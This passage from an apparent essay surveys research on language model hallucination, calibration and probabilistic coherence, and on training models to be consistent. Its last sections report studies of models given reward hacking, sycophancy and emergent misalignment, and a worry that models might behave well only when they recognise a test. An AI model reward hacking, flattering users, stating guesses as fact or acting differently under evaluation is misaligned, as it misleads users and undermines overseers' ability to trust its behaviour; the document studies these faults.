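If we read the model's probabilities for the possible dates as credences, they are the credences a rational person with no information should have. The problem is that the software then picks one of the dates at random and produces a sentence that states it as fact.

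A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. But it would give this reply a much higher probability than the reply has in the training text, so δ would be large and the theorem would allow an error rate of zero. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero because it trains a model to match the text. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect errors from a good text predictor, but they do not think hallucination is inevitable. A program could avoid errors by using a calculator and a list of known answers where they apply, and saying "I don't know" otherwise.

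For facts that follow no pattern, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" also estimates how many errors to expect. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least about 20 per cent of birthdays. The estimate uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that her next bird will belong to a new species is then about 20 per cent. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training text, many others probably do not appear at all, and a model can only guess at those. It may still get the facts it has seen once right, since it could memorise them.

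This explanation does not work well for invented references. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that researchers publicise their work, so most real articles should appear several times in the training text. They suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. If so, the model that cites Pickard and Lowe may have seen enough to answer correctly but failed to distinguish real articles from plausible combinations of names and titles.

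### Is it rational to guess?

Developers could use later stages of training to teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model is 30 per cent confident in an answer. A correct answer scores one point, "I don't know" scores zero, and a wrong answer loses L points. The expected score of answering is 0.3 − 0.7L.

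| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Expected score of answering | Confidence needed to make answering worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | Above 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | Above 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | Above 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | Above 90% |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should always guess. At 30 per cent confidence, guessing is no longer worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 0.43 points. In general, if the penalty is L points, a model should answer only if its confidence is above L/(1 + L).

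The way a test is scored can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed too, and answered 21.8 per cent correctly against o4-mini's 20.2.

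So guessing is rational relative to a reward for accuracy, in the sense that it is the best way to get that reward. But this doesn't show that the model is being rational when it guesses, because training can instil a habit because it earned points, without giving the model the aim of earning them. The habit can also persist where it no longer helps, like the student's rule of thumb after the examiners changed the questions. The nurse isn't awarding points for correct answers, and she may spend an hour in the library looking for a false reference.

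The reward also doesn't justify sounding certain. If a grader looks only at the answer, "perhaps 2014, but I'm guessing" should score as well as "2014".

If models are told the penalty for a wrong answer, researchers can test whether their guesses fit the stakes. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran this test on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models generally declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

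Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, which is a substantive failure. But a model that had accurate credences and ignored them would get the same score, and its failure would be structural. To tell the two apart, a researcher would also have to ask for the model's probability that each answer is right. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions closely fitted its probabilities, so overconfidence is the more likely explanation for strong models.

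The claim that benchmarks are the main reason hallucinations persist is less certain. The experiment shows which scoring rules would favour a more cautious model, but not whether developers would build one if the rules changed. Their interest in leaderboards makes it plausible that they would.

### Asking the same question again

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong. Because the answers differed, even someone who did not know the right date could have seen that the model was guessing.

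Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called semantic entropy, which they published in *Nature* in 2024. They ask a model the same question several times and group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, then

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose we ask a model ten times who wrote the article on napping nurses. If every answer names Pickard and Lowe, the entropy of the answers is 0. If four answers name one pair of authors, three another, two a third and one a fourth, it is about 1.28. If all ten differ, it is ln 10, or about 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is making the answer up.

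A model can give varied answers without having conflicting beliefs. A person with no idea who wrote the article might name a different author each time we insisted on a guess, and her credences could still be coherent. High semantic entropy is better evidence of low confidence than of conflicting beliefs. If the model states each answer as a fact, that suggests the last case in the table, a flat claim at low credence.

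The method cannot detect an error that the model repeats. Farquhar acknowledged this in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) and added that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is confident and systematic. The 2026 *Nature* experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows roughly how common repeated errors are. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the reply became "I don't know". The table gives results per 100 questions for prompts that did not mention penalties.

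| Model | Right before | Right after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models, but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. This may be because Opus had already declined about 33% of questions, while the others had declined between 1% and 7%. If Opus had held back most of its wild guesses, its remaining errors would be more stable. Most of the errors left after the check were probably ones the model had made twice, although it may also have misjudged some pairs of answers. The check also removed some of every model's correct answers, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would not use it.

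A repeated error may be an honest error or an unsupported belief. We cannot distinguish the two with this method, and would have to find out where the answer came from.

### Indifference to truth

Everything so far assumes that a model has beliefs that can be mistaken or in conflict. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject this description of false output in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They argue that programs like ChatGPT cannot be concerned with truth, and that their designers built them to produce text that looks like an attempt to tell the truth.

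They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes him explaining that a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to and may even say something true. On this view, the model does the same thing when it cites a real article as when it cites Pickard and Lowe, and only the result differs.

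If Hicks and colleagues are right, most of the earlier classification does not apply. A human bullshitter may be coherent, because he does not intend to tell the truth and so his false claims do not conflict with his intentions. A program with no beliefs or aims would be arational. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects on this ground that Frankfurt's concept applies only to agents. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, takes a middle position, that language models can bullshit but need not if they have suitable guardrails.

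Research on how models work internally supports Fisher's position more than a blanket charge of indifference. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of a model in which a circuit for saying "I don't know" was on by default. A familiar name produced a "known" signal that switched the circuit off. Sometimes the signal fired for a familiar name even though the model lacked the answer, and the model then made something up. This looks more like a faulty check on knowledge than the absence of any check, though the signal responds to familiarity rather than truth.

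The models in the *Nature* experiment also declined more questions when errors carried heavier penalties, so their answers depended to some extent on how likely they were to be right. Hicks and colleagues could reply that a bluffing salesman also becomes more careful when mistakes cost him money, yet still does not care about truth for its own sake. That is a fair point about motives, but coherence requires only that a model's claims fit its beliefs and aims. If a model aims to avoid penalized errors, a careless claim is a structural fault. The indifference view is most convincing for pure text predictors, which Hofweber and colleagues also thought had no beliefs.

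### How often do current models hallucinate?

Published rates depend heavily on what the benchmark counts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, has three measures:

- Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. It is 0 when right and wrong answers are equally common.
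- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting had the highest accuracy, 79 per cent, and the highest net score, 67. So it answered about 12 questions in 100 wrongly, and declined or only partly answered about 9. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21 or so questions it didn't get right, was therefore about 57 per cent, but only about 13 per cent of its definite answers were wrong.

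Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent. When they did not give the right answer, they almost always declined to answer. The rate does not show that they knew more. A model with 50 right answers, 2 wrong ones and 48 refusals would also have a rate of 4 per cent, but a net score of only 48. The next lowest rate, 8 per cent, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

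Fable 5.2's high rate is not in itself evidence of irrationality either. If a wrong answer is penalised as much as a right one is rewarded, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent confident, and some of those answers will be wrong.

Net scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0. On a later leaderboard, from before Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra ranked first with 44. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so these figures probably understate the improvement.

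Other tests measure different things. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, includes a measure of calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that gave only false answers, with 0 per cent confidence in each, would have no calibration error. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4 per cent, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas 2026). Small lapses matter a great deal on such a test, because a model that is right 99 per cent of the time would get the same question right ten times in a row only about 90 per cent of the time.

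*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) compared older and newer models on a behavioural measure of honesty about what they know. The newer model scored higher in all four pairs, including GPT-5.4-mini against GPT-4o-mini. With only four pairs, even a result this consistent has a p-value of 0.125, so it is weak evidence of a general trend.

Invented references seem to have declined the most. Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague took 50 widely cited quirks of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, and repeated the original prompts on twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models almost never invented references, according to Губайловский's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"). This is compatible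 with the many false citations in papers from 2025, because researchers were using older models then.

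## Can training or longer reasoning make models more coherent, and would that be good?

Invented references have become rare in the newest models, so developers may be able to remove incoherence too. Most methods that researchers have tried change a model's parameters. Others leave the parameters unchanged and either correct the model's answers or let it reason for longer before answering.

### Training a model on its own conclusions

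Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, ran an early experiment in which they trained 60 small T5 models from scratch on an artificial language. Every sentence in the language ranks one of 200 objects above or below another. The training texts came from 15 simulated authors, whose rankings were each consistent but differed from one another, so the experiment reproduced the problem of the three restaurant reviewers on a larger scale. To find a model's credence that *a* ranks below *b*, they hid the word for "below" and read off the probability the model gave it.

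The resulting credences were incoherent, so Betz and Richardson added 300 rounds of self-training. In each round, a model generated texts starting from sentences it strongly believed. They kept the texts the model scored highest, mixed in some of the original sentences, and trained the model on the result. In effect, the model drew consequences from its firmest beliefs and adjusted its other beliefs to fit.

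Self-training brought the credences closer to the multiplication rule for probabilities. It also reduced violations of a transitivity test, which requires the credence that a ranks below c to be at least the product of the credences that a ranks below b and that b ranks below c. However, coherent credences can fail this test. Someone who thinks the orders abc, bca and cab (lowest first) are equally likely has a coherent set of credences: 2/3 that a is below b, 2/3 that b is below c, and 1/3 that a is below c. She fails the test because 1/3 is less than 4/9. The multiplication results are therefore better evidence that self-training made the credences more coherent.

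One fault remained. When premises entail a conclusion, the credence in the conclusion given those premises should be 1, but it was often much lower if the model had strongly disbelieved the conclusion beforehand. Betz and Richardson reply that this rule does not apply to claims with a credence of 0. But it does apply to claims with a credence of 0.001, so their reply accounts for fewer of the failures than they suggest.

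They also gave the models a new sentence that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Models that continued self-training came to believe the new sentence and adjusted related beliefs, roughly as conditionalisation requires, while models that trained on the new sentence alone became badly inconsistent. This may help explain why model editing often changes one fact and leaves its consequences untouched. The experiment used a single tiny language, so it could not show whether the gains would carry over to other tasks.

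### Training on a Bayesian's predictions

In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), Linlu Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the predictions of a separate program that updates by Bayes' theorem. According to *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026), the models then updated their beliefs better in recommendation and shopping tasks. Andrews reports that the gains carried over to new tasks.

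When a model is trained to make predictions, each correct answer is a noisier guide to what the evidence supports than a Bayesian program's prediction is. Suppose a customer has twice chosen the cheaper of two flights, and the program gives an 80 per cent chance that she will do so again, but this time she picks the expensive one. Training on the correct answer pushes the model towards recommending the expensive flight, although nothing it had seen supported that. The model would learn what the evidence supported if it were trained on the program's prediction instead. With enough examples, it should learn the same thing from the correct answers.

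In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), including Qiu, compared training on the Bayesian program's outputs with training on the correct answers. The first led to nearly Bayesian behaviour, and the second fell short of it. The model trained on the program's outputs represented the quantities in Bayes' rule in its middle layers, and its recommendations depended partly on the belief represented there. Swapping these internal beliefs between the two models transferred part of the advantage. This is better evidence of a change in belief than good recommendations alone, because a model could learn to imitate good recommendations without representing any probabilities.

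### Training for stable answers or accurate forecasts

The probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B gave when it answered one question repeatedly drifted at first and then settled. Kim and colleagues trained this drift out of it and out of OLMo 3 7B by minimising

loss = average of H(later probabilities, earlier probabilities)

where H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the earlier probabilities match the later ones. They hold the later probabilities fixed, so that only the earlier ones move. If a model gives answer C a probability of 0.5 at first and 0.7 once it has settled, training moves its first figure towards 0.7.

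Kim and colleagues trained only on questions from a common-sense quiz, but the drift also decreased on two other sets of questions. Accuracy hardly changed. The effect on Llama's calibration depended on the prompt. When the prompt included five answers that the model had given independently, the trained model's calibration error was lower on all three sets than the original model's with the question alone. With only one such answer, it was lower on one set and higher on the other two. Because the training target is the model's own later opinion, a model that tends to settle on a false answer will learn to give it sooner.

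In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make Qwen3 8B a better forecaster, without aiming to make it more coherent. They ran the ten consistency checks by Paleka and colleagues before and after training. The average arbitrage score, which measures the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against inconsistent forecasts, fell by 15 per cent. It fell by 75 per cent for conjunctions and 33 per cent for paraphrases, but consistency on negation got worse. A second measure of inconsistency improved by only 4 per cent overall.

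De Finetti's theorem about squared error gives a reason to expect some improvement in coherence. But it does not guarantee that every gain in accuracy makes a model more coherent, as the result for negation illustrates. Fine-tuning for other purposes may even make models less coherent. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 and found violations of transitivity only in the versions fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions.

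### Correcting answers afterwards

Developers can also leave the model alone and repair its output. *Dutch books and money pumps* (Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, 2025) showed that models' incoherent probabilities leave them open to Dutch books, and their intransitive preferences to money pumps. Andrews describes the paper's remedy as post-processing the model's outputs. For example, a program could replace Nora's credences with the nearest coherent ones before anyone sees them.

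Paleka and colleagues' program adjusted a model's forecasts to the values a trader would push them to. It improved consistency most on negation, then on paraphrase, and repeating the correction improved it further. But the gains did not reliably carry over to other checks, and the underlying model remained as incoherent as before. Such a program also has to generate related questions and run the model on them, which takes a lot of computation when a claim has many logical relations.

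### Making incoherence costly

Andrews proposes using measures of incoherence as penalties in training. A developer would generate artificial problems, collect the model's answers, and measure how incoherent they are. For probabilities, the penalty would be L, the profit a bettor could guarantee. For purchases, it would be the shortfall from a perfect score on Afriat's index or on the graded version of Echenique and Saito's test. Nobody has to know the right answers, so a developer can produce problems easily and in large numbers. A second model could look for problems on which the first is likely to fail. The developer could also present each problem in several wordings and penalize conflicts between the answers.

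This is a proposal without a training run. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also proposes Dutch books as the basis of a training objective.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, make a wider case. They point out that ordinary training scores each answer separately, whereas many faults show up only when we compare answers. A flattering reply to one user may look reasonable until we see the model tell another user the opposite. They would therefore score groups of answers, for instance by maximising

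ordinary training score + λ × consistency score

where λ sets how much consistency matters. The same approach covers answers that should agree across wordings, users or languages. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, used a related method to make models' answers agree better across 26 languages.

Training for coherence still needs the ordinary accuracy score. Suppose we penalise a forecaster by average squared error plus λL. Nora's penalty is 0.49 + 0.05λ. Otto, who is coherent but almost certain that it will stay dry in a fairly rainy place, has a penalty of 0.98. If λ is above 9.8, Nora would lower her penalty by adopting Otto's credences. The coherent version of Nora has a lower penalty than either of them, at 0.485, but training does not always find the best solution. Pres and colleagues worry about a similar outcome, in which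 a model avoids contradiction by becoming too cautious to say anything useful.

A developer also has to choose the right conditions. Pres and colleagues suggest that a model should give opposite verdicts on two statements that contradict each other. This works for a claim and its negation, but not for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Melbourne is the capital of Australia", which cannot both be true but are both false. The condition would penalize a model for correctly rejecting both. The probability axioms require only that the model's credences in the two statements add up to at most 1. Andrews's penalties have an advantage because the theorems behind them establish which conditions to impose.

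### What a penalty of zero would guarantee

If L is zero for a batch of questions, some probability function fits all the answers, so those answers are probabilistically coherent. Similarly, if the other two penalties are zero, some utility function, or some combination of beliefs and risk-averse utility, explains the model's purchases, apart from the exact ties that Afriat's index can miss.

The guarantee covers only the answers in the batch. Adding questions can raise L but never lower it, so a model that scores zero may score higher on a larger batch. A score of zero also wouldn't identify a single utility function, since many different functions can fit the same finite list of purchases. A developer who knew that a model's choices were coherent might therefore still be unable to predict its choices in unfamiliar situations.

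A zero penalty also doesn't show that a model's beliefs are true. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent. This forecaster is perfectly coherent on any set of questions.

### Is longer reasoning enough?

If a model already has a reasoning mode, using it is cheaper for developers than further training. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning mode improved compliance with the axioms of expected utility, and it raised the scores of five of the six models in Ajayi and colleagues' study of preferences. But Potash found no link between longer reasoning and coherent probabilities. *LLM Rationality* reports diminishing returns from longer reasoning in tests that included GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4, but it examines how well answers serve a target value, not whether they are coherent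 with one another.

Reasoning changes a model's context but not its parameters, yet it can still make answers agree across conversations. Someone who has never memorised 17 × 24 will get 408 every time she works it out correctly. Similarly, a model that derives its probabilities from the same figures by the same method will give compatible answers in separate conversations, even though no text passes between them.

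This becomes harder when the reasoning calls for judgement. In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked how likely the next return was to fall in certain ranges. They asked 14 questions about each of 100 combinations of stock and date, asking each question in a separate session, and left reasoning at its default setting. The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average L of 0.002, so it could typically have become coherent by changing each probability by about 0.2 percentage points. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an L of 0.199.

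GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when Andrews and Sarkar told it how many past returns fell within each range. When they told it to count the returns itself and then apply its judgement, it became much less coherent, perhaps because it counted or adjusted differently in different sessions. Adding a news headline about the company also made its answers less coherent, although a forecaster would want that kind of information.

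Reasoning gives a model something like a stable attitude when it reliably leads to the same conclusion. We credit people with believing that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002 even if they have never thought about it, and an interpretationist could say the same of a model that always works out the right sum. If a model estimates the same risk differently in each conversation, its view is coherent at most within each conversation. Developers can also combine training and longer reasoning by training a model on the conclusions its reasoning reaches, as the self-training experiment did on a very small scale.

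### Would coherent models be better?

One benefit of coherence is that it makes a model's preferences much easier to learn. Mazeika and colleagues described 500 possible states of the world, which form 124,750 pairs. If a model ranked all 500 without ties or cycles, an efficient sorting method would recover the ranking from fewer than 4,000 comparisons, and we could predict every other choice. If its preferences formed cycles at random, we would have to test every pair. An agent whose values change with the wording of a request is also hard to trust with anything important, even if most of its choices are good.

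Coherence may also make a model's bad values easier to find. Andrews suggests first testing whether a model's choices fit any utility function, then examining the functions that fit. Researchers found the alarming exchange rate between American and Japanese lives in GPT-4o's choices only because those choices were consistent enough to imply one.

But coherent answers can all be false, and inconsistency is often how we notice a false one. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same man, which showed that it was guessing. If its developers had trained it to give the same date every time, it still would not have known his birthday, and its guessing would have been harder to detect. Training for consistent answers should therefore also reward a model for saying that it does not know.

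Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when a model starts with bad habits. They deliberately gave each of seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, one of four faults:

- exploiting loopholes to score well on a task (reward hacking)
- behaving badly in general after training on narrow bad advice (emergent misalignment)
- agreeing with users' wrong answers (sycophancy)
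- relying on an irrelevant cue

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table shows how often each fault became less common. It also shows how each fault's frequency changed under activation training, which makes a model's internal activity the same whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue.

| Fault | Runs in which it became less common | Average change under activation training |
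|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points |
| Irrelevant cue | 50% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens fragile habits and strengthens stable ones. The sycophantic models nearly always validated and praised the user in the same way, whereas reward hacking took many forms. Their numerical evidence is indirect because it compares the outputs of a small and a large model rather than measuring how steady either model is. In a control experiment, training models on their own most probable answers also reduced reward hacking but did not increase sycophancy. Part of the drop in reward hacking may therefore come from retraining in general, while the increase in sycophancy seems to come from selecting or revising answers for consistency.

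The increase was also concentrated in models that had not already been fine-tuned as assistants. In Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the base versions and left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned ones. These were artificial faults in fairly small models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems, but they show that consistency training can make a model worse.

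Philosophers who favour the wide-scope reading of coherence requirements would expect that a model, like Ava, can become coherent in a good way or a bad one. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method for making models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. In one example, a model states a rule that requires it to refuse a request, but then complies. Training can remove the mismatch by making the model refuse or by relaxing the rule. Both changes raise the consistency score equally, so training needs some other criterion to favour the safer one.

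Pres and colleagues also discuss the worry that a more consistent model might recognise when someone is testing it and behave well only then. The easiest way for a model to be consistent across very many situations may be to form a stable picture of itself, including what it tends to do and how people treat it, and this could help it recognise tests. They reply that a model trained to describe its behaviour faithfully would be easier to oversee, and might even report an intention to deceive. This is optimistic, because developers can check the descriptions only against behaviour they have observed.

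Some penalties would also remove features that people may want to keep, such as caution about unknown odds. The test on purchases raises a similar problem for agents like Iris, who has no preference between her egg and her album. An agent with such gaps in its preferences might buy one basket when it could have afforded the other, and later do the reverse. The penalty would push it to rank everything, which would defeat Thornley's proposal to build such gaps into AI agents for safety. Penalties on moral choices would face Queloz's objection to filtering out conflicts between values.

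The case for training models to be coherent is stronger for credences than for preferences. Coherence is part of having accurate credences, and developers can reward accuracy at the same time. The value of coherent preferences depends on what the model prefers, and a model that pursues bad aims consistently may do more damage than one whose aims keep changing. Africa and Mani advise developers to deal with stable faults such as sycophancy before they train for consistency, and to test the model again afterwards.
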